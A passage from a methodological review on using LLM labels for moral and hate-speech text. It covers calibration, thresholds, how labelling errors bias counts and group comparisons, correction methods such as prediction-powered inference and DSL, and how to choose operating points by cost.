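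Shubeli and colleagues then trained BERT on Llama's most confident answers, without any human labels from the new dataset, and its AUC rose to 0.861. This suggests that a researcher using a closed model that returns no scores could still get scores by fine-tuning a small classifier on the model's yes-or-no labels. Without token probabilities, though, the researcher would have no equally easy way to keep only the confident answers.

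Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, got much weaker results from eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Averaged over the models, the AUC ranged from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people. They used different posts, and pooling scores from 30 prompt configurations probably also lowered the AUC, because a harmless post under a prompt that produces high scores could outrank a hateful post under one that produces low scores. Shubeli and colleagues avoided this by averaging each post's scores before calculating the AUC.

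The same models have very different operating points at the default threshold. Gemma 3 27B found 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, while Qwen3-4B found 52% of those and only 24% of the hateful posts about Muslims.

In the closest equivalent for moral foundations, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities ranked texts about as well as a classifier trained on another corpus.

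### Calibration

A score can rank texts well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning wrong as a probability. To check calibration, researchers sort labelled texts into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of texts in that band labelled moral. The average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each band, is the expected calibration error.

A score with a low calibration error can still be useless. A labeller that gave every text a score equal to the prevalence would be perfectly calibrated but unable to separate any two texts. Zhang and colleagues found a milder case, in which Mixtral's confidence in its answers looked well calibrated on one dataset because it clustered between 50% and 70% and the model happened to be right 61% of the time.

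*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Stated confidence is usually the less well calibrated of the two in models trained with reinforcement learning, according to work cited in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Such rankings are provisional, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that they depend on several choices about how to obtain the two scores.

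Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, corrects the scores with two numbers, a and b, which the researcher fits to a sample of texts with human labels:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative b corrects for a model that labels too many texts as moral. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −2. A text with an original score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, which become 0.5 × 4.6 − 2 = 0.3, or a probability of 0.57. An original score of 0.9 becomes 0.29, and 0.5 becomes 0.12. A researcher who wants to flag texts that are more likely moral than not would therefore flag only those with an original score above 0.98.

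As long as the slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the texts in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't change. It can't make a model better at recognising loyalty. It only turns the scores into estimates of probability, which a researcher can use to set a threshold.

Adjusting calibrated scores is also a more reliable way to account for prevalence than stating it in the prompt. Suppose that 30% of the labelled sample was moral but only 5% of a new collection is. If the texts within each class are otherwise similar, the researcher can subtract 2.1, the difference between the log-odds of 30% and 5%, from every text's log-odds. The text with a corrected score of 0.57 then drops to 0.14. Laubrock's ideal judge would make this adjustment, which the language models made too weakly or too strongly.

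### One threshold per label, and a new one after every change

Each foundation needs its own threshold, because a model can be lenient about one and strict about another. With the simple prompt, Sonnet 3.7's criterion on tweets was 0.00 for care and 1.01 for loyalty. Its FPR for loyalty was 7% and its FNR was 71%. If its scores had been available and followed equally wide bell curves, a lower threshold could have brought both rates to about 32%. The same reduction for care would have produced many more false positives.

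A threshold fitted to one model can fail on the next release. Dong and colleagues found that one release of Mistral-Small-24B acted too rarely and another too often, though both had the same number of parameters.

Rewording the prompt has a smaller but similar effect. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, rewording the instruction typically shifted the average probability of hate by 6 to 10 percentage points, and by 22 points in the smallest model. Unchanged posts near the old threshold then cross it.

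A new corpus can change both how a model ranks texts and what a given score means. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam-style questions. In English, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. A correction fitted to English texts could therefore be badly wrong for the same model in Hausa or Swahili.

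Even with the same prompt, the direction of a model's errors can reverse from one set of posts to another. Zhang and colleagues tested Mixtral on several sets using one multiple-choice prompt, with the options "A: Yes" and "B: No". It labelled every post in one set hateful, but in another it flagged no harmless posts and missed 84% of the hateful ones.

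## What do labelling errors do to research findings?

Labelling errors change how common moral language appears to be, and they can shrink, enlarge or reverse the differences a study reports between groups. The effect depends on the error rates, how common the moral content is, and whether the labeller makes errors equally often in every group.

### Counts

The share of texts a labeller flags combines the moral texts it finds with the other texts it flags by mistake. If p is the true prevalence,

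flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose that 10% of the comments on a forum appeal to loyalty. At the error rates Skorski and Landowska estimated for Reddit comments in *Beyond Human Judgment*, the average human coder (FNR 52.4%, FPR 5.4%) would flag 9.6% of the comments, and Claude Sonnet 4 (FNR 8.7%, FPR 19.5%) would flag 26.7%. Sonnet's balanced accuracy is much higher than the human coder's (86% against 71%), but it would flag nearly three times as many comments as actually appeal to loyalty.

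The coder's total is close to the truth only because two large errors cancel. About half of the coder's flags are wrong, and the coder misses a similar number of real appeals to loyalty. The errors cancel exactly when p, the true share of comments that appeal to loyalty, equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 9.3% for the coder and 69% for Sonnet. If 30% of the comments appealed to loyalty, the coder would report 18% and Sonnet 41%, so each would be off by 11 or 12 points.

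### Differences between groups

For many studies, the total matters less than a comparison, such as whether one forum appeals to loyalty more than another. A labeller with the same error rates in both groups reports the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR (see the section on metrics). Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The factor is 0.42 for the average coder and 0.72 for Sonnet, so the model does better on comparisons.

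| | Truth | Average coder | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty in forum A | 10% | 9.6% | 26.7% |
| Loyalty in forum B | 20% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
| Difference (points) | 10 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Ratio of B to A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last row shows that Sonnet's advantage depends on whether the researcher reports a difference or a ratio. Sonnet's false positives raise the measured rate in both forums by a large and nearly equal amount, which hardly affects the difference but pulls the ratio towards 1. A researcher who used Sonnet's labels to report that forum B appeals to loyalty "27% more often" would be further from the truth than one who used the coder's labels.

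The advantage also reverses when the moral label is the explanation rather than the outcome, as in a study of whether appeals to loyalty attract more upvotes. The researcher then compares flagged with unflagged comments, and both groups contain mistakes. If the errors are unrelated to upvotes, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a different factor, which is precision plus the share of unflagged comments that lack loyalty, minus 1. With loyalty in 10% of comments, this factor is 0.44 for the coder and 0.33 for Sonnet. If appeals to loyalty earned ten extra upvotes, the estimate from Sonnet's labels would be about three, because two-thirds of the comments it flags don't appeal to loyalty.

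### A test on human values

Yeste and Rosso tested how well a classifier's labels can be used to count the values expressed in text. They used 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, which experts had labelled for the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. The classifier averages the probabilities from three DeBERTa-based models. They turned these probabilities into counts in several ways and compared the counts with the experts' labels.

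| Method | Value mentions, relative to the experts' | Size of differences between manifestos and news | Size of differences between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Threshold with the best macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted counts | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 |

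A perfect method would score 1 in every column. A size of 0.72 means that a true difference of 10 points appears as about 7.

The usual thresholds gave inaccurate counts. The default of 0.5 missed so many values that the count was 39% too low. The threshold chosen for macro-F1 made the count too high, for the reason given in the section on metrics.

A prevalence-matched threshold is the score at which the classifier labels a value in as many validation sentences as the annotators did. False positives and false negatives then cancel in the total, as they did for the human coder. These thresholds brought the total within about 1% of the annotators' count. Macro-F1 was 0.336, against 0.335 with the threshold tuned for it, so comparing benchmark scores would not reveal that the prevalence-matched counts were much more accurate.

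This success partly reflects how closely the test sentences resembled the validation sentences. Simply reporting each value's share of the validation sentences would have given an average error of 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.21 using the classifier. When Yeste and Rosso used the same thresholds to count values in one language at a time, the totals were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

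Correct totals didn't guarantee correct comparisons. Averaging calibrated probabilities gave an exact total but shrank the differences between manifestos and news by a third. Of the 13 differences that were statistically significant under this method, five were not significant in the experts' labels.

Differences between languages shrank at every threshold. Of the 684 comparisons (19 values for each of 36 pairs of languages), 126 are significant in the experts' labels, and prevalence-matched counts detected only 49% of those. These results are harder to interpret because some of the differences that the classifier did not detect may come from the labelling habits of the teams that worked on each language.

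Yeste and Rosso also tested four small LLMs. The best of them, Gemma-2-9B, counted 61% or 86% too many value mentions when prompted, depending on whether another classifier first removed sentences that seemed to express no value. After fine-tuning, it counted 54% too few. The prompted model also reversed one finding. The experts found Stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but the model reported 1.7% and 4.9%. Larger models might count better, but the experiment did not include any.

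### Adjusted counts

If the error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the flagged share to get the true prevalence:

estimated prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers who count with classifiers call the result an adjusted count. For Sonnet's 26.7%, it gives (26.7 − 19.5) / (91.3 − 19.5), or 10%, which is correct.

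The formula is sensitive to the FPR, especially for a rare label. Suppose Sonnet's FPR is 15% on the new forum, but the researcher uses the 19.5% measured elsewhere. Sonnet would flag 22.6% of the comments, and the adjusted count would be 4.4% instead of the true 10%. If the FPR on the new forum were 10%, the adjusted count would be −2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, since dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator.

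Error rates can differ between the groups being compared, as they do in Yeste and Rosso's data. For the value "Universalism: concern", which covers equality and justice, the classifier found 55% of the manifesto sentences that expressed it and wrongly flagged 8.1% of those that did not. In news, the rates were 41% and 2.8%. Suppose that 14% of manifesto sentences and 4% of news sentences express the value. The classifier would flag 14.7% and 4.3%, a difference of 10.4 percentage points when the true difference is 10. The estimate is close because the extra false positives in manifestos widen the gap by about as much as the usual attenuation narrows it.

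The adjusted count then corrects for attenuation that isn't visible in the data. Most of the sentences come from news, so the overall true positive rate is about 45% and the overall false positive rate is about 3.3%. With these rates, the formula turns observed shares of 14.7% and 4.3% into about 27% and 2.5%, and a true difference of 10 points becomes 25. In the real data, adjusted counts increased a difference from 10.2 to 30.4 points. Across all values, they enlarged differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version of the method.

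Measuring error rates separately in each group removes this bias, but it needs far more labelled text. When Yeste and Rosso tried it, their estimates were too noisy to detect any of the nine significant differences between manifestos and news.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that needs no error rates. The researcher draws a random sample from the collection, has people label it, and measures how much the model overcounts or undercounts there. Subtracting that error from the model's count for the whole collection gives the estimate:

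estimate = flagged share in the collection − (flagged share in the sample − human-labelled share in the sample)

Suppose that Sonnet flags 26.7% of the comments in a large collection for loyalty. In a random sample of 500 comments, it flags 28%, and people find loyalty in 11%. Sonnet overcounts by 17 percentage points in the sample, so subtracting 17 from 26.7 gives a corrected estimate of 9.7% for the whole collection.

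Because the method assumes that the sample and the collection come from the same population, a researcher comparing two forums needs a random sample from each, so that the correction can differ between them. The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that its errors follow any pattern.

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

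where n is the number of human labels and N the number of texts in the collection. The second term is negligible when N is very large. An error here is the model's label minus the human label, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. If the model is accurate, its errors vary less than the human labels themselves do, and the interval is narrower than one based on the human labels alone.

For a rare foundation, that condition can fail. With loyalty in 10% of comments and Sonnet's error rates, the errors vary more than the human labels. A researcher with 500 human labels and several hundred thousand comments would get these intervals:

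| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ± 2.6 points |
| Adjusted count | ± 4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuning (PPI++) | ± 2.3 points |

Ignoring Sonnet would give a more precise estimate than either of the first two corrections. PPI++, a later version of the method, avoids this by letting the data decide how much to rely on the model:

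estimate = human-labelled share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the collection − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, while a λ of 0 does not use the model's labels at all. The best λ in this example is about 0.33. Even with that value, Sonnet's labels for the entire collection improve precision only as much as about 155 more human labels would.

Yeste and Rosso found a larger benefit when they applied the original method to each language, using calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. With about 58 annotated documents per language, the method detected 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. With about 22 documents per language, it detected 60%, compared with 51%. With about six, the correction was so noisy that it did worse than the uncorrected counts.

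### Design-based supervised learning

Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in 2023. It lets the researcher label some kinds of text more often than others, as long as the chance of selecting each text is known and never zero. A model predicts the human label of every text, and texts that people have labelled then get a correction:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

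Suppose the prediction for a comment is 0.3 and the comment had a 5% chance of being selected for labelling. If nobody labels it, its corrected label is 0.3. If someone labels it and finds loyalty, the corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.05 = 14.3. If they find no loyalty, it is 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.05 = −5.7. These values make no sense as labels for one comment, but they make the average right. A comment that appeals to loyalty has a 5% chance of getting 14.3 and a 95% chance of getting 0.3, which averages to 1. The same calculation for a comment that doesn't appeal to loyalty gives an average of 0. The researcher uses these corrected labels in the analysis, such as a regression.

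The averages would be the same if the prediction were something other than 0.3. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that DSL therefore remains valid even if the LLM's labels and the model built on them are arbitrarily wrong. Bad predictions only make the corrected labels more variable, which widens the confidence interval.

The two methods don't always perform as well as the theory suggests. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four datasets, including one of offensive German tweets. On average, both methods estimated regression coefficients more accurately than the available human labels alone, and DSL was usually the better of the two. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than the human labels alone. The researchers ruled out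 several explanations and could not find the cause. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

### False positive labels and false positive findings

False positive labels can cause either false positive or false negative findings. A false positive finding, or Type I error, is a study's conclusion that a difference or relationship exists when it doesn't. A false negative finding, or Type II error, is a failure to detect one that does exist.

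If the labeller wrongly flags the same share of texts in every group, the errors mostly cause false negative findings, because they shrink the measured difference between groups and add noise. In the two-forum example, a researcher would need about 3.3 times as many comments with Sonnet's labels as with perfect labels to have the same chance of detecting the difference, and about 4.6 times as many with the average coder's labels.

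False positive findings arise when error rates differ between groups. Suppose loyalty appears in 10% of comments in each of two forums, but Sonnet's false positive rate is 19.5% in one and 22.5% in the other. Sonnet would flag 26.7% of comments in the first forum and 29.4% in the second. With 500 comments from each forum, this gap of 2.7 points would usually not be statistically significant. With 10,000 from each, it almost certainly would be. Labelling more text with the same model therefore makes the false finding more likely.

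Errors in moral labelling could easily create a false difference between groups. Language models tend to flag passages that contain moral words but make no demand, as in the Moralization Corpus. If people in one forum often discuss wars and court cases, the model's labels may make that forum appear to moralize more than another, even if its members make no more moral demands.

### The word "you"

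Yue and Vance traced a false finding of this kind to a single word. Many researchers have asked whether online discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate. In 1.25 million news comments with human labels, toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points for each level of reply. With Claude Haiku 5.5's labels, it rises by 0.93 points per level.

Haiku tends to mistake comments that address someone as "you" for toxic ones. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so false positives increase with depth. When Yue and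 Vance rewrote the comments in a 5% sample to remove "you", about two-thirds of this increase disappeared.

They also derived a formula that separates this kind of error from ordinary attenuation. The trend a labeller reports is the sum of three parts:

- the true trend multiplied by TPR − FPR
- a part that comes from false positives being more common at some depths than at others
- a similar part for true positives

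The first part can shrink a trend but can't reverse it unless the labeller is worse than chance. The second part, structured false positives, accounted for 90% of the distortion in Haiku's result.

The standard correction divides Haiku's trend by its TPR − FPR, which is 0.46. This removes the shrinkage but also more than doubles the false part of the trend. The corrected trend was a rise of 2.02 points per level, more than twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected one. Yue and Vance tried the same correction on 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend, and in 56% of them it moved the estimate further from the human estimate.

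Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion, and so did letting it reason at length before answering. Yue and Vance prove that high overall agreement with the human labels does not prevent this distortion. Even with a kappa of 0.9, far above that of any LLM they tested, a labeller's output could produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where its few mistakes are.

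A researcher using Haiku's labels on a sample of 10,000 of these comments would reach a different conclusion (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) than with the human majority's labels 70% of the time, and with samples of 50,000 or more, every time. Labels from a single human rater also changed the conclusion in 15% to 37% of samples, depending on size, but never reversed it. Toxicity differs from moral content, and language models may react differently to "you" when they look for loyalty or fairness. The formula still applies to any yes-or-no label.

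### How often do LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions?

The broadest evidence comes from *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 LLMs label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

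The name "LLM hacking" alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the choice of model and prompt changes the result, and the researcher may make that choice innocently. The table shows the results for the best and worst models and for labels assigned at random.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
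| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show (Type I) | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that they do show (Type II) | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction (Type S) | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

Baumann and colleagues report that the best models lead to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure is the average of two rates: Type I errors among hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and Type II and Type S errors among the rest. Like balanced accuracy, it gives both groups equal weight, so the share of wrong conclusions in a real field of research would depend on what proportion of its hypotheses are true.

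Larger models missed and reversed fewer findings, but size had a smaller and less consistent effect on false findings (Type I errors). From the smallest model to the largest, the rate of false findings fell by about five percentage points in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, stayed at 26% in the Llama family and rose by about four points in the Qwen3 family. GPT-4o's rate was about the same as that of Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and more than three times the rate for random labels. Random errors rarely create a difference between groups, so many of GPT-4o's false findings probably come from errors that are more common in one group than in the other.

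Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the LLM's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false finding (a Type I error), even though the two results are almost the same. The Type I error rate was close to 70% for hypotheses with p-values just above 0.05. But errors were still common far from that threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

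A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of those with a significant difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference in 70% of cases.

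None of the 37 tasks is about moral foundations. The closest are three hate speech tasks, which involve labelling whether a post is hateful, what kind of implicit hate it contains and which group it attacks. They account for 162 of the 2,361 hypotheses, about 7%. The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing, so the average of 31% is a poor guide to the risk for moral labels in particular.

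Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how risky it was to use an LLM for it. But they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was perfect in most of the tasks for which it was known. The result therefore can't show that disagreement is harmless, and filtering moral text this way would remove many of the hardest cases.

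They also found high risk in some tasks where the LLM's weighted F1 was above 0.93. This metric weights each class by how common it is. If a label applies to 3.5% of texts, a program that never uses it has a weighted F1 of 0.95 but can't detect any difference between groups. The LLM may therefore have done poorly on rare labels in some of the tasks where it scored high.

### What corrections cost

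Baumann and colleagues tested whether a sample of human labels could prevent these errors. Simply replacing some LLM labels with human ones did little, and the Type I error rate remained at 30% to 38%. DSL and a similar method, confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced Type I errors. Confidence-driven inference has people label the texts where the LLM is most likely to be wrong, and it brought the rate down to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the Type II error rate by up to 60 percentage points.

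As the earlier intervals for loyalty show, precision after a correction depends mostly on the number of human labels, and a few hundred are too few to detect a small difference. The uncorrected analysis treats every LLM label as correct, so it detects more true differences but also reports many false ones. When a corrected study finds no difference, its wide confidence interval lets readers see that the result is inconclusive. An uncorrected study can report a false difference with a very narrow interval, which gives readers no such warning.

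Using only the human labels gave the best results on average. With 1,000 of them, the overall risk fell to about 20%. This seems to conflict with Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, who found that corrections improved on human labels alone. But they measured the accuracy of the estimates, while Baumann and colleagues compared verdicts on significance. Many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets were also small, and human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset. An LLM can add little when people have already labelled half of the texts, but it can add more when a researcher has 1,000 human labels and a million comments.

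Newer methods are designed to get more from each human label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the LLM's probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no answers, which can make corrected regressions more precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) corrects prevalence estimates when texts keep arriving and people can check only some of them. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, selects comments for human labelling that most affect the result and whose labels are hardest to predict. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its confidence intervals were a quarter narrower than DSL's, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

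*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* replaces the human labels with several imperfect measurements of each text. Any such method has to assume something about how the measurements' errors are related, as the Dawid-Skene method does. This assumption is risky if the measurements come from LLMs, since different models often make the same mistakes.

Methods that rely on human labels treat those labels as the truth, so they can't correct systematic errors in them, as *Beyond Hard Labels* notes. This matters for moral text if people miss as much as Skorski and Landowska estimate. In the example of the two forums, the true difference in loyalty was 10 points, but Sonnet's labels gave 7.2 and the average coder's gave 4.2. A researcher who used the coder's labels to correct Sonnet's would end up, on average, with 4.2.

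## How should an operating point be chosen and checked?

The best operating point depends on how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. With that ratio, the user can compare operating points by their expected cost per text:

expected cost = prevalence × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses this formula for decisions such as fraud detection. The costs can be money, hours of reading or a judgement of how bad each error is. Only their ratio affects the choice, so the cost of a false alarm can be set to 1.

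For example, Skórski and Landowska gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 two prompts. Under the inclusive rule, about 10.6% of the Reddit comments express loyalty.

| Per 10,000 comments | Simple prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| FPR | 9.1% | 34.8% |
| Misses | 619 | 271 |
| False alarms | 814 | 3,111 |
| Share of comments flagged | 12.5% | 39% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| TPR − FPR | 0.33 | 0.40 |

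The longer prompt avoids about 350 misses and adds about 2,300 false alarms, so it is better than the simple prompt only if a miss is more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The user could also skip the model and flag either nothing or everything. Of these four options, flagging nothing is best if a miss is less than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, the simple prompt is best between 1.8 and 6.6, the longer prompt is best between 6.6 and 21.5, and flagging everything is best above 21.5.

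### The threshold for a calibrated score

If a model returns calibrated scores, the user can work out the best threshold from the costs alone. Suppose a comment has a 15% chance of expressing loyalty, and a miss costs nine false alarms. Leaving the comment unflagged has an expected cost of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the user should flag it. The two options cost the same when the score equals

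threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 10% here. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because calibrated scores already reflect it. If the costs change, the user moves the threshold. If prevalence changes, the user corrects the scores first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this ability to adapt an immensely useful property of calibrated classifiers.

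Few researchers choose thresholds this way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which gives misses and false alarms equal weight, was the most common metric at two of the three.

Users often can't name an exact ratio. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, says it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid, but for the loyalty comments, "a miss is worse" is compatible with all four options. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's expected cost over a plausible range of ratios. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as three to ten false alarms would compare classifiers at thresholds between 9% and 25% and ignore how they perform outside that range.

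### Which rule suits which use

Researchers more often choose a threshold by a standard rule. Each rule implies some view of how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, even if the person using it has never considered the question.

| Rule | Better prompt for loyalty | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected cost | Depends on the costs | Chosen by the user | Screening for human review |
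| Fewest misses with FPR capped at 10% | Simple | Varies with the classifier | Accusations and content removal, with a check on precision |
| Highest Youden's index (TPR − FPR) | Longer | 8.4 | Measuring the size of differences between groups |
| Highest F1 | Simple | 4.2 | Collecting examples of a rare label |
| Matched prevalence | Simple | Varies with the classifier | Counting |

Youden's index ranks operating points in the same order as balanced accuracy. Smits shows that it weights the two errors equally only at a prevalence of 50%, although many users believe it always does. At any other prevalence p, it weights a miss (1 − p) / p times as heavily as a false alarm, regardless of how serious the user considers each error. This ratio is 8.4 for loyalty, but would be 2.3 if loyalty appeared in 30% of comments.

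The figure of 4.2 for F1 comes from the rule that extra flags raise F1 only if the share of them that are correct is greater than half the old F1. For the simple prompt, half the F1 is 19%. Only 13% of the longer prompt's extra flags are correct, so they lower F1.

**Screening for human review.** A false alarm takes up a reader's time, so the user can often estimate its cost relative to a miss and choose the threshold that minimises expected cost. If the team can read only 500 comments a day, that limit determines the threshold, whatever the costs. The team should read the 500 comments with the highest scores, and compare models by how many moral texts each model's top 500 contains.

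When a system's labels are used to remove content or accuse someone, capping the false positive rate (FPR) limits how often innocent people are harmed. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) sets a cap for a detector of AI-written text, since a false positive could lead to a student being accused of cheating. Liang and Li score a separate sample of human-written texts and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than the permitted share. The true FPR will differ somewhat from the cap. With 1,000 texts and a cap of 5%, it will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

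Even when the FPR is low, most removals can be wrong. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on trained native speakers' labels for 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. At that prevalence, a system with an FPR of only 1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 tweets per million. Even if it caught all 2,900 hateful ones, 77% of its flags would be wrong. A platform that removes posts automatically therefore needs a minimum precision as well as a cap on the FPR. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of eight languages. GPT-5.1, which they tested without examples, reached high recall only with very low precision.

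A cut-off chosen to match prevalence can give an accurate total and still get many individual labels wrong. In *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026) compared cut-offs on a short memory and thinking test. The prevalence-matched cut-off found 50% of the patients with impairment in at least two areas, while the cut-off with the highest Youden's index found 75%. They recommend prevalence matching for studies that estimate how common impairment is, but they recommend neither method for screening or diagnosis.

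**Comparing groups.** If error rates are equal across groups, the operating point with the highest Youden's index shrinks differences between groups least, but it may not be the best one for detecting them. In the earlier example of two forums, with loyalty in 10% and 20% of comments, the measured gap would be 4.0 points with the longer prompt and 3.3 with the simple prompt. But the longer prompt's many false alarms add noise, so a researcher using it would need about 35% more comments to have the same chance of a significant result.

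### Which error is worse?

Kozminski University's article on *Beyond Human Judgment* compares a sensitive model to a concert security guard who may irritate people by asking for extra checks but is less likely to let in someone dangerous. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate speech moderation, also treats a miss as the more serious error.

The opposing argument is that false alarms silence people. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. AutoMod had a low FPR overall, but on the dataset where it made most of its false alarms, nearly 73% of the wrongly flagged messages contained profanity. The audit suggests that AutoMod relies too much on swear words, but to confirm this we would also need to know how many of the correctly passed messages contained them. In Tonneau and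 colleagues' data, classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, so a person who posts the abuse they received could have the post removed.

Users seem to consider the two errors about equally bad. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the decisions of a fictional social network. On average, participants rated a missed hateful post −28.1 and a wrongly flagged harmless post −16.7. Lammerts and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, though these two ratings suggest the reverse.

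Participants also rated correct decisions, giving 36.3 for leaving a harmless post alone and 18.2 for catching a hateful one. The weight of an error is the difference between the ratings of the wrong decision and the right one, which is 53 points for a harmless post and 46 for a hateful one. On a different scale, used by a second group, the differences were 137 and 139. With 68 people per scale and eight posts per situation, the study can't settle which error users mind more, but it gives little support for assuming that one is far worse.

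Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a text is flagged. If a moderator reads it, the guard comparison is fair, because a false alarm takes only a minute or two to check. If the platform deletes it, a false alarm means the writer loses a post. In research, nobody loses a post, but false alarms can make a community look more moralizing or hateful than it is. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a guide to evaluating medical tests, describes choosing which error matters more as a clinical decision, not a statistical one. For moral text, too, the user has to decide this before looking at a ROC curve.

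### How many texts a check needs

Published error rates are only a starting point, since a new prompt or corpus can change them. A researcher needs human labels for a sample of the texts under study. The number of positive texts needed to estimate an FNR is

n = 1.96² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / margin²

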